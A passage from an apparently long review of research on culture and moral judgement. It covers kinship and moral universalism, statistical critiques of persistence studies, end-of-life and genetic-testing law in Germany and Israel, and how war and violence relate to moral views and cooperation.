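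### Loyalty to the group and rules for everyone

The economist Benjamin Enke studied morality more directly in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019). He distinguishes communal values, which bind people to a particular group, from universal values, which apply to everyone. Moral universalism is the tendency to put universal values first. Of the values in moral foundations theory, care and fairness are universal, while loyalty and authority are communal.

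Enke's index of kinship tightness also uses the *Ethnographic Atlas*, and combines data on extended families, couples living with parents after marriage, lineages and localised clans. Across 83 preindustrial societies, emphasis on loyalty to the local community was more than one standard deviation higher in societies with the tightest kinship than in those with the loosest. Tight-kinship societies also had longer taboos on sex after childbirth, which Enke uses as a measure of purity.

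Enke then matched these historical groups to people alive today. People whose ancestors had looser kinship ties place more weight on universal values relative to communal ones, and less on purity. They report more guilt relative to shame, and are more willing to punish wrongs against others, relative to avenging wrongs against themselves. The pattern appears both between countries and among migrants in the same country. It also agrees with Curtin and colleagues' finding that people in societies with tighter kinship excuse accidents less. However, problems with measurement invariance also affect these comparisons of purity scores.

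Religion has a different role here than in the Church hypothesis. Historically, societies with loose kinship ties were more likely to worship a god who cares about human morality, even when compared only with other societies in the same present-day country. Today their descendants seem less likely to believe in hell. Enke suggests that belief in such gods first helped people without large families cooperate, then became unnecessary once parents were raising children with universal values anyway.

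Enke also examines whether disease shaped kinship. Where malaria was common, travelling to deal with strangers was dangerous, which favoured close local families. Together, malaria risk and reliance on hunting and gathering account for almost a quarter of the variation in kinship tightness. This is compatible with the Church having changed Europe, but it implies that most of the world's variation in kinship needs an explanation other than the Church.

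### Is moral universalism growing?

Many writers, including the philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Steven Pinker, believe that people's moral concern has gradually expanded from family and tribe towards all humanity. In *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, Jetter (2024) tested this using about 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 in American and British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. For each year, he subtracted the share of words about loyalty and authority from the share about care and fairness.

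The result fell in every language, by two to three standard deviations between the first decade of the 1800s and the 1990s. It rose again late in the twentieth century in French, Italian and both kinds of English, which may be why people who lived through those decades think concern is expanding. Greater use of religious words was associated with fewer communal words, while greater use of reasoning words was associated with more words of both kinds.

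A change in the kinds of books that publishers print could make all moral words rarer, but it would not easily explain why communal words became more common in English, French and Spanish. A bigger problem is that a book attacking blind loyalty uses many of the same words as one praising it. Countries also abolished slavery and extended the vote during these two centuries, so the word counts are weak evidence that people came to care less about outsiders, though they give a reason to doubt that universalism has grown steadily.

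### Why neighbouring places are not independent

Suppose Italians use more olive oil in the south and trust strangers more in the north. Across 92 provinces, olive oil use will then appear to predict distrust, and so will anything else that is more common further south. Neighbouring provinces share much of their climate, economy and history, so together they provide fewer than 92 separate pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, there are only two observations, the north and the south. Ordinary statistical tests assume that every province adds new information, so they make the result look far more certain than it is.

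The same problem arises when comparing countries, including the country clusters in studies of crash dilemmas. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, add that related cultures share many traits because they inherited them together, whether or not one trait causes another.

The economist Morgan Kelly has made this criticism of "persistence studies", which explain present differences between places by their distant past. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied basic checks for geographical trends to 25 of these studies and found that effects typically shrank by more than half. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how easily false results arise. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave them two unrelated characteristics, each of which tended to be similar in nearby towns. A standard test should find a "significant"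 relationship between the two in about 5% of simulations, but it found one in about 38%.

Conley and Kelly then reanalysed one main result from each of 30 persistence studies. They controlled for smooth geographical patterns in each analysis, so that a broad north–south or east–west trend would not be mistaken for an effect of history. They also calculated uncertainty from a few large regions, usually four, because averages over large regions are more nearly independent of each other than values from single places. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level.

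Conley and Kelly retested one finding from Schulz and colleagues, the relationship between kinship intensity and individualism across countries. Under the original method, about 38% of randomly generated maps with similar geographical clustering also appeared to predict individualism. With the new method, the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.28, meaning that a relationship at least this strong would appear 28% of the time if there were no real one. Enke's result about malaria and kinship also lost significance (p = 0.38), but they did not retest his results about moral values.

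### Replies and rival explanations

The new method can also miss real effects. With four regions, a result has to be considerably stronger to count as significant. If the Church spread gradually across the map, removing smooth geographical patterns will also remove some of the Church's influence. Conley and Kelly accept that an insignificant result does not disprove an effect, and say they are not trying to refute individual studies. They did not retest Church exposure, the passenger's dilemma or the data on immigrants' children.

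Schulz and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism and repeated their country analyses with a correction for proximity and shared ancestry. The results generally held. But Conley and Kelly show in simulations that such corrections can still produce too many false positives when places resemble each other over long distances. The immigrant comparison is a better reply because it compares people living in the same country. Part of the problem remains, though, because the mothers' countries of origin are neighbours, so Moroccan and Algerian families, for example, are not two independent tests of the effect of kinship.

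Voth (2020) defends the wider field in *Persistence*. He accepts that in many studies researchers credit the wrong cause or try different analyses until one is significant, but he questions whether the recent critiques are valid and concludes that persistence is real. He later co-wrote *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026), which provides software to detect and correct for the statistical problem of very strong dependence between places.

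A later paper, *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits*, reanalysed the country data to test a rival historical cause, a society's distance from innovations. Church exposure and distance each predicted eight of ten traits when analysed separately. When they were analysed together, Church exposure still predicted six and distance four. The Church hypothesis did somewhat better, but distance can also account for many of the same differences. With this study's larger set of controls, Church exposure no longer predicted diplomats' parking tickets.

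Other explanations are harder to rule out. The Church may have expanded first into places that were already prosperous or had weaker clans, or it may have changed people's attitudes through the schools and Roman institutions it brought rather than through its marriage rules. Schulz and colleagues adjusted their regional results for Roman roads, medieval universities and monasteries, and population density in the year 500, and Church exposure usually remained significant. These are rough proxies, however, and none of them shows how strong European clans were before the bans. The team acknowledges that it cannot firmly establish that the marriage rules caused the change without a decisive natural experiment.

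The evidence linking close kinship to communal morality is stronger than the evidence that the medieval Church loosened kinship ties. Enke found the link among migrants within countries. Schulz and colleagues looked at immigrants' children whose ancestral countries had spent less than 120 years under the Church's marriage rules. In this smaller group of about 4,000 people, more intensive kinship still went with more conformity and less trust. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because both take their measures of kinship from the same atlas.

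## End-of-life decisions and genetic testing in Germany and Israel

Researchers have used focus groups and interviews to compare how people in Germany and Israel judge difficult medical cases. Both countries have advanced hospitals, and people in both refer to the murder of patients by Nazi doctors when they debate medical ethics. But the two countries' laws differ sharply. Germany lets patients refuse life-sustaining treatment at any stage of an illness, while Israel forbids doctors to switch off a dying patient's ventilator, even if the patient asks. Israel is more permissive than Germany on genetic testing before birth.

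### The law on refusing treatment

An advance directive is a written instruction about the treatment a person wants, or doesn't want, if they later become unable to decide. *What the patient wants…* (Inthorn, Schicktanz and colleagues, 2014) explains that Germany's 2009 law requires doctors to respect a directive whatever the stage of the illness. People can use forms from the Ministry of Health, medical associations, patients' groups or churches. Germany's Catholic and Protestant churches oppose euthanasia, in which a doctor deliberately ends a patient's life, but they accept withholding treatment (not starting it) and withdrawing it (stopping it) if the patient wishes.

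A 2023 reform moved the German rule to another section of the Civil Code without changing its substance. The law on assisted suicide has changed more. Parliament banned organised assistance in 2015, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2020, ruling that people have a right to end their own lives and to seek help doing so. In 2023 parliament rejected two bills that would have regulated this help.

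Israel's Dying Patient Act gives patients less control. The act, translated into English as *The Dying Patient Law, 2005* (2005), covers people whom a doctor expects to live no more than six months even with treatment. Doctors must respect such a patient's refusal of new treatment, but section 21 forbids them to withdraw continuous treatment, such as a ventilator, if this could cause death. Doctors may still withhold the next cycle of a cyclical treatment, such as dialysis, or decide not to restart a continuous treatment that stopped by accident.

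Few Israelis use the Act. Klipper-Dugma reports in *Planning for the end* that about 4% have filed a directive or appointed someone to make medical decisions for them, compared with about a third of Americans. The Act's official form lists 13 treatments that a dying patient can refuse in advance, or 18 for the last two weeks of life, and people have to renew it every five years.

Israeli courts had been more permissive before the Act. In 1996 a court allowed Itay Arad, who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), to have his ventilator disconnected once he became fully dependent on others. ALS gradually paralyses the body, including the muscles used for breathing. In 2000 a health minister from the ultra-Orthodox Shas party set up a committee to draft new rules and chose Avraham Steinberg, a rabbi and physician, to chair it. *Advance Directives in Israel* (2023) interprets this as a backlash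 against the courts, and adds that halakha, Jewish religious law, plays no important role in most Israelis' values. The Act may therefore reflect the power of religious parties more than the beliefs of Israelis in general.

### Why withdrawing treatment might be worse than withholding it

In the Orthodox interpretation of halakha behind the Act, the sanctity of life takes priority over a patient's wishes. Withholding treatment can be acceptable because it lets the illness take its course, but withdrawing treatment is an action that shortens life. Ravitsky (2005) points out in *Timers on ventilators* that this distinction rules out withdrawal even when death at that moment would be an ethically appropriate outcome.

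Jewish jurists disagree on this question. In a 1993 case about a toddler with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system, Justice Elon of Israel's Supreme Court argued that halakha, or Jewish religious law, allows doctors in principle to withdraw a ventilator from a suffering patient. The Act wrote a different reading of halakha into law.

Secular philosophers disagree about the distinction too. *Making Decisions About Artificial Ventilation at the End of Life* (Gilbar and Karako-Eyal, 2017) summarises the debate. Miller, Truog and Brock argue that turning off a ventilator causes the death of a patient who depends on it. McGee replies that the illness causes the death, and that the ventilator was only delaying it. He imagines a doctor keeping a patient alive by squeezing an oxygen bag by hand. A doctor who doesn't squeeze again seems to be withholding the next breath,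 and it is hard to see why the same decision should become a killing when a motor replaces the hand.

McGee's example shows that the line between withholding and withdrawing treatment can depend on the equipment. It doesn't show that both are permissible, since someone who thinks a doctor must keep squeezing the bag will object equally to switching off the machine. The question then is whether doctors have a duty to prolong a dying patient's life against the patient's will.

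A ban on withdrawal also changes the decision to begin treatment. A patient who might have tried a ventilator for a week has reason to refuse it, because doctors could not later withdraw it. Families often insist on ventilation anyway. Peter Vernon Van Heerden, who directs an intensive care unit in Jerusalem, told Hadassah Magazine (2019) that he sees patients with no chance of survival who are ventilated because "the community expects it and the rabbis demand it". He said doctors elsewhere would never have ventilated them. *Mechanical ventilation in medical departments* (Schwartz, Jarjoui and Yinnon, 2019) reports that ventilated patients occupied 10–15% of internal medicine beds at another Jerusalem hospital. It puts the chance of survival for ventilated patients on ordinary wards at 25–30%.

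Gilbar and Karako-Eyal interviewed Israeli physicians and found that they did not always keep to the Act's limits, particularly when a patient asked to come off a ventilator, when an emergency left little time, or when relatives were involved.

### The ventilator timer

Steinberg's committee looked for a way to let patients come off a ventilator without anyone withdrawing it, and chose a timer. The idea comes from the Sabbath clock, which religious Jews use to turn lights on and off on the Sabbath, when they may not do so themselves. The Act permits the timer by counting a continuous treatment as cyclical if doctors plan in advance to deliver it in cycles "using appropriate technological means".

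Siegel-Itzkovich's article *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested*, from about 2013, describes how the timer would work. It runs in 24-hour cycles, each like one squeeze of McGee's oxygen bag, and a light or alarm goes off after 12 hours. The patient or a representative can ask for another cycle at any time. If the patient has decided against prolonging life and nobody renews the treatment, the ventilator stops at the end of the cycle and doctors withhold the next one, as the Act allows.

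Critics can fairly call this a legal fiction, because the patient dies from the same lack of ventilation at a moment people have chosen. A defender could answer that the timer also requires someone to decide each day to continue, so a patient can try a ventilator without committing to it indefinitely.

The timer seems never to have entered routine use. Around 2013 the Health Ministry set aside money for ten devices, at 50,000 shekels each, but Charles Sprung, the intensive care specialist testing them, said they had had persistent technical problems and he couldn't predict when they would be ready. Sprung's safety trial planned to include 20 patients. Its registry entry, Hadassah Medical Center's *Safety of the Automatic Respiration Transfer System*, lists its status as "Unknown". In 2019 Schwartz and colleagues gave "None" as the current practice for removing ventilators from dying patients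 in Israel, and did not mention a timer.

Courts have since approved a different method. In 2014 an ALS patient asked to come off a ventilator, and the attorney general proposed that doctors gradually lower the oxygen to 21%, the level in ordinary air, instead of disconnecting the machine. The court agreed, although the patient did not have the six-month prognosis that the Act requires. Religious critics objected, and the Movement for a Jewish State said the decision harmed the breakthrough that had led to the Act (Library of Congress, 2015).

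A Tel Aviv court approved a similar request in July 2025 from Michael Podolsky, a 44-year-old man with ALS who could move only his eyes and feared losing even that way to communicate. Ynetnews' *ALS patient undergoes court-approved euthanasia at Sheba hospital* reports that doctors sedated him, then gradually reduced the oxygen and the ventilator rate. Podolsky died on 25 September, according to *My life now is hell and I want to end it* (2025). The judge reasoned that reducing treatment to a minimum, without adding anything, preserved the principle of passivity. He also relied on the Patients' Rights Law, since nobody was forcing treatment on a patient who refused it.

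Turning a ventilator down until a paralysed man dies is hard to distinguish morally from turning it off. The method has some religious support, though. In slides for Torah in Motion, a Jewish educational organisation, Halperin rejects withdrawal but lists gradually reducing the ventilator's settings as a halakhic option. The ban on withdrawal remains, but a patient with a lawyer may be able to get round it. The 2014 ruling came from a lower court and does not bind other judges. Assisted suicide is still illegal, and parliament rejected a bill to allow it in 2016.

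### Focus groups in both countries

To learn how ordinary people judge these cases, Inthorn and colleagues held eight focus groups in 2010 and 2011, with 29 people in Germany and 30 in Israel. Two of the four groups in each country were made up of "affected" people, who had cared for someone with a terminal illness. The other two groups, one religious and one secular, had no such experience. The religious participants were Christians in Germany and non-ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel.

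Every group discussed an unconscious 89-year-old woman whose advance directive refuses life support. In the first version, doctors must decide whether to start it if her heart or lungs fail. In the second, she is already on a ventilator when her relatives produce the directive. A third story involves a patient in untreatable pain who asks a doctor to help end her suffering.

In the first version, all groups thought doctors should follow the directive, although a few people in both countries wanted to limit this to patients with no hope of recovery. The second version divided the groups, with Israelis generally opposed to disconnecting the ventilator. One secular woman thought it was "like killing her". A religious Israeli man cited the *Shulchan Aruch*, a sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, which forbids moving even a pillow from under a dying person's head to hasten death.

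Germans tended to consider the two versions morally similar, but the Christian group was less sure. One Christian argued that an unventilated patient might go on breathing, whereas a patient who depends on the machine will die when disconnected. This argument depends on how certain death is, not on the distinction between acts and omissions, so it would not apply if the patient would certainly die either way. Another man in the same group said doctors should turn off the machine because the patient wanted it.

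In both countries, many people favoured disconnecting the ventilator if the woman had no chance of recovery. An Israeli man from an affected group suggested waiting two or three weeks first. Even supporters worried about the doctor who would have to disconnect it. Inthorn and colleagues argue that ethicists who consider withholding and withdrawing treatment equivalent should take this reluctance seriously, because it affects conversations at the bedside. They may be right about the conversations, but distress about an act is weak evidence that it is wrong.

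Caring for a dying relative made surprisingly little difference to people's views on euthanasia. A German man recalled his father begging to be killed with a stick, yet such memories did not give affected people clearer answers. Another affected German wanted the doctor to help the patient in pain, but he also wanted the state to prosecute the doctor because he feared what legalisation would lead to. Experience made more difference to views on who should decide. Some people without such experience thought relatives would be too emotional, while affected people wanted to be involved despite the burden. Germans tended to trust families with the final decision, while many Israelis preferred doctors.

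Inthorn and colleagues had expected a larger effect, because affected and unaffected people often disagree strongly about genetic testing and organ transplants. They suggest that media coverage has made everyone familiar with dilemmas about dying. Their two categories may also have been too crude. A daughter who regrets prolonging her father's life and one who regrets ending her father's treatment both count as affected, but they might draw opposite conclusions.

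### Jewish participants in San Francisco

*Beyond cultural stereotyping* (Schweda, Schicktanz and colleagues, 2017) reports on 12 groups with 82 people, including 23 in California. The other 59 are almost certainly the participants whom Inthorn and colleagues had already described, since the numbers in each country match and the research teams overlap. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence about Germany and Israel.

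The Californian groups consisted of residents and volunteers at the Jewish Home San Francisco. All of them identified as Jewish, and about half identified as religious. The table summarizes the overview by Schweda and colleagues.

| Participants | Is withdrawing morally different from withholding? | Euthanasia | The state's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian Jews, religious and secular | No | Mixed or accepting | Distrusted as representing Christian values |
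| Secular Germans | No | Mixed or reluctant | Trusted if it leaves decisions to individuals |
| German Christians | Yes | Mixed or reluctant | Trusted if it leaves decisions to individuals |
| Secular Israelis | To some extent | Reservations | Trusted as a neutral authority |
| Religious Israelis | Yes, strongly | Opposed | Trusted as following Jewish law |

Official religious doctrine did not predict how the Jewish and Christian groups viewed the distinction between withholding and withdrawing treatment. People at the Jewish Home unanimously rejected the distinction, although halakha is its best-known source. German Christians upheld it, although their churches accept both practices.

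Schweda and colleagues think people's position in their society helps explain this. Religious Israelis belong to the majority in a Jewish state, and one was confident that the Act had become law only because the rabbis agreed to it. The Californians belonged to a minority in what one called "primarily a Christian country", and several worried that other people's religion would limit their choices. The five-country study by Wormley and colleagues also found differences between Jews in Israel and the United States, with Israelis agreeing more that immoral thoughts are as bad as actions.

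Minority status is only one possible explanation, though. Many of the Californians were old and living in a care home, and the volunteers had mostly worked with dying people. For one woman in constant pain, the right to end her life was an urgent personal matter. California legalised physician-assisted dying in 2016, after these discussions. American Jews who call themselves religious are also less often Orthodox than religious Israelis. The study cannot separate the effects of age, illness, denomination and country.

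The two papers also summarise the German and Israeli discussions differently. Inthorn and colleagues report that, apart from the religious Israelis, participants overall favoured legalising assisted suicide and euthanasia under strict controls, although the paper also quotes two German men who opposed legalisation. Schweda and colleagues describe "strong reservations" about euthanasia among Israelis in general, and reluctance among Germans. Both descriptions could be accurate, since many people supported legal change while fearing abuse, but the papers give different impressions of what secular Israelis think.

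### The memory of Nazi "euthanasia"

Between 1939 and 1945, German doctors, nurses and officials murdered at least 200,000 disabled and mentally ill people under a programme the Nazis called "euthanasia". The victims had not asked to die. The programme's organisers described them as burdens on the nation and said their lives were not worth living.

Germans who oppose euthanasia or assisted suicide often use this history in a slippery-slope argument. They argue that if the law lets doctors end the lives of suffering patients who ask, doctors and officials will get used to the idea that some lives are not worth continuing, and may then apply it to patients who haven't asked, especially if care is expensive. The Nazi programme is evidence that doctors are capable of this. In the focus groups, a secular German woman worried that ending treatment because a patient might survive with a disability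 would soon go in the direction of Auschwitz.

In interviews cited by Inthorn and colleagues, Israeli Holocaust survivors answered differently. They saw profound differences between killing people against their will and helping a patient who asks to die, and warned against comparing the two. Their reply challenges the first step of the argument, because a doctor who acts at a patient's request doesn't need to believe that the patient's life is worthless. The Nazi programme also did not grow out of respect for patients' requests, so it is poor evidence that such respect leads to mass murder.

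The survivors' reply doesn't address every worry about abuse. People can ask to die because they are pressured or lonely, and people in both countries feared that relatives would encourage a death to save money or get an inheritance. One German woman mentioned nursing-home costs of 1,500 euros a month. These fears do not depend on the Nazi past, so safeguards and evidence from countries with legal euthanasia are more relevant to them than events in 1940.

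Remembering Nazi medicine can also lead to different policies. The same history can justify a strong right to refuse treatment, because it shows what happens when doctors and the state decide whose life matters. This may help explain why Germany is wary of euthanasia but still lets patients refuse nearly any treatment. In Israel, survivors' views had little influence on the Act, and religious law had much more.

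### Genetic testing and two lessons from the Holocaust

Schicktanz, Raz and Shalev (2010), in *The cultural context of patient's autonomy and doctor's duty*, note that earlier research found Germany far more restrictive than Israel about the beginning of life, whereas Israel appears stricter about dying. A general tendency towards caution or permissiveness therefore can't explain either country's laws.

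Israel offers free carrier screening, which tests prospective parents for gene variants that could cause disease in a child. *Genetics and genomic medicine in Israel* credits screening with nearly eliminating Tay-Sachs disease among Jews and describes national testing for cystic fibrosis and other conditions. Germany has no such programme for cystic fibrosis, although carriers are at least as common there.

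*Between social hypocrisy and social responsibility* attributes part of the contrast to different lessons from the Holocaust. Many Germans draw the universal lesson that society must protect every human life and its dignity, including the lives of disabled people, while many Israelis conclude that Jews must be strong enough to survive. On this second view, the crime was the attempt to destroy the Jewish people, so a test that helps Jewish parents have healthy children does not repeat it.

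*Between social hypocrisy and social responsibility* (2010) draws on interviews with 14 German and 30 Israeli genetic counsellors, who advise people about inherited disease. Most of the Germans treated Nazi eugenics, the attempt to control who could have children, as a warning for their own work. One said it had shown how "in an amazingly short time civilized society can lose control". Most of the Israelis thought the comparison irrelevant because they were giving families information, not serving a state ideology. One Israeli did see a connection, saying that Jews had been slaughtered for being different and "now we have zero tolerance for others".

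Earlier surveys found a similar contrast. About 13–14% of Israeli counsellors, but no more than 1% of German ones, agreed that reducing the number of harmful genes in the population was an important goal of counselling. Israelis were also about six times as likely as Germans to say that knowingly having a child with a serious genetic disorder is socially irresponsible. Still, most Israeli counsellors rejected the goal of reducing harmful genes in the population.

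The interviews may also exaggerate the contrast. The researchers asked directly about eugenics, and told some German counsellors about their more permissive Israeli colleagues. Several Germans then complained of hypocrisy in their own country, saying that people publicly praise diversity while privately wanting tests and abortions, and that anyone who admits this risks criticism. National memory may have affected what these counsellors felt free to say more than what they believed.

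Raz (2009), in *Lay perceptions of genetic testing in Germany and Israel*, found that lay people in the two countries differed when they made cultural arguments about testing, but not when they discussed personal decisions. Someone can think that widespread testing would make society less tolerant and still want a test before having a child. These views are not necessarily inconsistent, because the first is about what kind of society to live in and the second is about a particular family.

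The counsellor interviews date from 2000 to 2003, and German practice has loosened since. In 2011 parliament allowed genetic testing of embryos before implantation in limited circumstances. Since 2022 public health insurance has paid, in individual cases, for a blood test that can detect signs of Down syndrome in a fetus. But Nov-Klaiman, Bowman-Smart and Horn (2024), in *Negotiating severity behind the scenes*, explain that the severity of a fetal condition still neither justifies population screening nor provides a legal ground for abortion. *Non-invasive prenatal testing in Germany* reports continuing fears, made stronger by the country's history, that routine testing would lead to the disappearance of people born with disabilities. In 2026, *Reproductive carrier screening* was still calling for a broad public debate before Germany could introduce carrier screening.

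### Predicting a patient's wishes from culture

Hospitals sometimes give staff guidelines on what Jewish, Christian or Muslim patients want at the end of life. Researchers have also proposed algorithms that would estimate the wishes of unconscious patients. Schweda and colleagues object to both. They argue that more data would not solve the problem, because people interpret, revise and sometimes abandon the views of their religion or nation. For example, a Jewish woman in San Francisco said that ten Jews would probably have ten different ideas about what being Jewish means.

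The focus groups illustrate this well, but they can't show how accurately culture predicts people's views in general. Participants volunteered, and more of them than usual had a university education. The samples included no Jews in Germany, no Christians in Israel or California, and no ultra-Orthodox Israelis, so comparing religious Germans with religious Israelis also means comparing Christians with Jews. Each of the two countries had only one specifically religious group, with at most nine people, and people in a group may go along with whoever speaks first. The religious Israelis' unanimous opposition to euthanasia may reflect a widely shared conviction or the influence of a few confident speakers.

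Statistical models may still be useful, because people can resemble others in their community even when they think for themselves. Religious Israelis in these discussions opposed euthanasia more consistently than anyone else. A model could use such a pattern to make better-than-chance guesses about a group, though it would often be wrong about individuals. The better objection is that a doctor has no good reason to consult an average of people who share a patient's religion if the patient can speak or has left clear instructions.

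Many patients cannot say what they want. Israel's Dying Patient Act presumes that a person wants to live, and lets doctors consider a close relative's account of what an unconscious patient wanted. But the relative may be guessing, and may rely on the same assumptions about religion as a stranger would. Schweda and colleagues recommend helping people discuss and record their wishes while they still can. In an Israeli survey of 720 people over fifty, cited in *Advance Directives in Israel*, only seven said that a health professional had contacted them to discuss the care they would want at the end of life.

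## Personal experience of war and violence

War often affects people of the same religion, country and even village very differently, so researchers can study its effects by comparing neighbours. However, some people choose to fight, and armed groups often choose their victims, so people who have experienced violence may have differed from their neighbours before it happened.

### Colombian paramilitaries and the poisoned coffee

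*Outcome-oriented moral evaluation in terrorists* (Baez, Herrera and colleagues, 2017) compared 66 imprisoned members of a right-wing Colombian paramilitary group with 66 non-criminal men of similar age and education. The prisoners had all been convicted of murder, with an average of 33 victims each. Both groups came from the same region, so regional culture is unlikely to explain any difference between them.

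The men read 24 short stories and rated each from 1 (totally forbidden) to 7 (totally permissible). In one, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. This story has four versions, which differ in what she believes the powder is and what it really is.

| Story type | Grace believes it is | It is really | Paramilitaries' ratings, compared with non-criminals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Sugar | Sugar | No significant difference |
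| Accidental harm | Sugar | Poison | Less permissible |
| Attempted harm | Poison | Sugar | More permissible |
| Successful harm | Poison | Poison | No significant difference |

Non-criminals considered attempted harm worse than accidental harm. The paramilitaries thought the reverse. They considered it worse to kill a friend by mistake than to try to kill her and fail. Baez and colleagues call this judgement "outcome-oriented" because the result counts for more than the intention.

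They also suggest that the paramilitaries' moral code puts ends before means, but the stories don't test this. The poison wouldn't serve any worthy goal of Grace's, and someone could condemn her accident and still refuse to kill for a cause. Ideology is also an unlikely explanation, since only about 13% of the group's ex-combatants joined for ideological reasons.

Baez and colleagues combined each man's ratings of accidental and attempted harm into one score, which is higher the more he condemns accidents and excuses failed attempts. A randomly chosen paramilitary would score higher than a randomly chosen non-criminal about 91 times in 100. Measures of intelligence, aggression and emotion recognition separated the two groups less well.

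The score would still be a poor way to find terrorists, and Baez and colleagues don't claim it can predict who will become one. At the best cut-off, it correctly identified 86% of the paramilitaries but misclassified 16% of the non-criminals as paramilitaries. If one man in a thousand were a paramilitary, it would flag about 186 innocent men for every paramilitary it correctly flagged.

Using the score also means assuming that judging by intention is correct. Like the paramilitaries, Yasawans and Himba in the ten-society study gave intention little weight, but this does not imply that they are violent. The paramilitaries are unusual because they differ so much from other men in their own region.

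### Did violence cause the pattern?

Years in an armed group may teach men to care about outcomes. Men who already cared little about intentions may also have been more willing to join, or more likely to stay. Difficulty recognising emotions could also be responsible, since the paramilitaries were worse at recognising them, and men who recognised them poorly tended to judge by outcomes. Nobody tested the men before they joined, so the study cannot show which explanation is right.

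Baez and colleagues also tested a group of jailed murderers with no paramilitary background, whose answers resembled those of the non-criminals. This suggests that neither prison nor having killed someone is enough to produce the pattern. But the group had only 13 members, according to Mind Hacks' *Not the psychology of Joe average terrorist* (2017). That is too few to rule out a moderate difference. Among the paramilitaries, time in prison was not significantly related to the ratings, which is further weak evidence against prison as the cause.

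Young Colombians who lived through the conflict as children judged differently from the paramilitaries. *Emotional Competences in Adolescents Exposed to Colombian Armed Conflict During Their Childhood* reports that they assigned harsher punishments for deliberate harm, but only light ones for accidents. If exposure to violence alone made people judge by outcomes, these adolescents should have punished accidents harshly too. Taking part in organised violence may have a different effect from living near it, or paramilitary groups may attract unusual men. The comparison is rough, because the adolescents chose punishments and the paramilitaries rated how permissible actions were.

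### War and religious participation

Selection is less of a problem among villagers, especially where attackers knew little about the people they attacked. One team used surveys of 1,709 people in 71 villages to examine whether civil conflicts in Sierra Leone, Uganda and Tajikistan had made people more religious. They measured exposure by counting "yes" answers to between three and twelve questions, depending on the survey, about lost property and about violence that people had suffered or witnessed, or that had affected their families. The last column of the table compares people whose exposure was above average with everyone else.

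| Country | People | Main religions | Years since the conflict | Extra membership of religious groups among the more exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 584 | Islam, Christianity | 8 | 12 percentage points |
| Uganda | 713 | Christianity | 5 | 14 percentage points |
| Tajikistan | 412 | Islam | 13 | 41 percentage points |

The relationship also held within villages, after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education and other characteristics. When war exposure was one standard deviation higher, membership of religious groups was 6 percentage points higher in Sierra Leone and Uganda, and 19 points higher in Tajikistan. War exposure predicted membership of religious groups more consistently than membership of sports teams, neighbourhood associations or other secular groups.

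The difference was still present up to thirteen years after the fighting. It was largest where the most time had passed, but this doesn't show that the effect grows with time, because the three countries differ in many other ways and the surveys didn't follow the same people. They also asked about membership and attendance, not about belief or moral judgement.

Even so, the finding makes it harder to separate the effects of experience and religion on moral judgement. Suppose a Tajik woman loses her brother in the war, joins a religious group and then becomes stricter about sexual morality. A researcher who controls for religiosity will compare her with equally religious neighbours and attribute the change to religion, although it began with the war. But if she was devout before the war, a researcher who ignores religiosity may attribute her strictness to the war. Choosing the right analysis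 requires knowing people's religiosity before the war, which the three surveys did not record.

### Generosity towards insiders and outsiders

Economists often measure generosity with the dictator game, in which a person divides money between themselves and an anonymous recipient who has no say. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed 16 studies of war and cooperation, many of which used such games. People exposed to more violence behaved more generously and cooperatively towards members of their own group, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would move an average person to roughly the 60th percentile. The effect on behaviour towards outsiders was only 0.04 standard deviations and could be due to chance.

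In one study of young street footballers in Sierra Leone, those who had experienced more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and received more yellow and red cards. *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases* found a similar contrast in Georgia and Sierra Leone, where war made people more egalitarian towards their own group, but only if they experienced it between the ages of about 7 and 20.

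The outsiders in these games were often not wartime enemies; in Sierra Leone, for example, they were people from a distant village. Findings about insiders also vary more than the average suggests. In Tajikistan, where the civil war often set neighbours against each other, people who had experienced more violence trusted anonymous fellow villagers less. In Kosovo, violence reduced trust but increased political participation, according to FREE Policy Briefs (2025).

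*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025), a much larger review, combined 172 studies from more than 50 countries and found less encouraging results. Exposure to violence was associated with joining more social groups, but not reliably with altruism or trust in people generally. It was more consistently associated with hostility towards former enemies and identification with one's own side. These effects are small, about 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, but they mostly held up in the studies with the strongest designs.

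Barceló's measure of altruism combines gifts to all kinds of recipients, so the result does not directly contradict the earlier finding about insiders. The review found that war exposure had no reliable effect on support for harsher punishment of groups involved in violence, an outcome closer to moral judgement than altruism is. Exposure also did not reliably make people less tolerant of minorities who had no part in the conflict.

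This last result is relevant to a theory that Bauer and colleagues discuss. Groups in conflict may do better if their members follow shared norms, so war may strengthen people's commitment to the moral norms already common around them. War would then increase opposition to homosexuality where most people condemn it, but not where most people accept it. The average effect across many countries could therefore be close to zero even if the theory is correct. Testing the theory would require comparing the effect of war in places with different norms.

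Studies of refugees also suggest that war makes people warier of particular groups. In *War exposure, altruism and the recalibration of welfare tradeoffs*, 1,521 refugees from Syria and Iraq were less willing to help outsiders, men and younger people, whom they saw as more threatening. War exposure strengthened this bias. The task measured whom refugees would help, and someone may refuse to help a stranger out of fear without thinking the stranger deserves less.

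Refugees also have to judge what happened to them and what they did to survive. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the distress people feel when they or others violate their moral beliefs. *A Longitudinal Investigation of Moral Injury Appraisals Amongst Treatment-Seeking Refugees* found that distress about one's own acts and distress about others' acts were related to different experiences and had different psychological consequences over time. Researchers would miss this distinction if their questionnaires covered only whether someone has experienced war.

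### Turkey's deployment lottery

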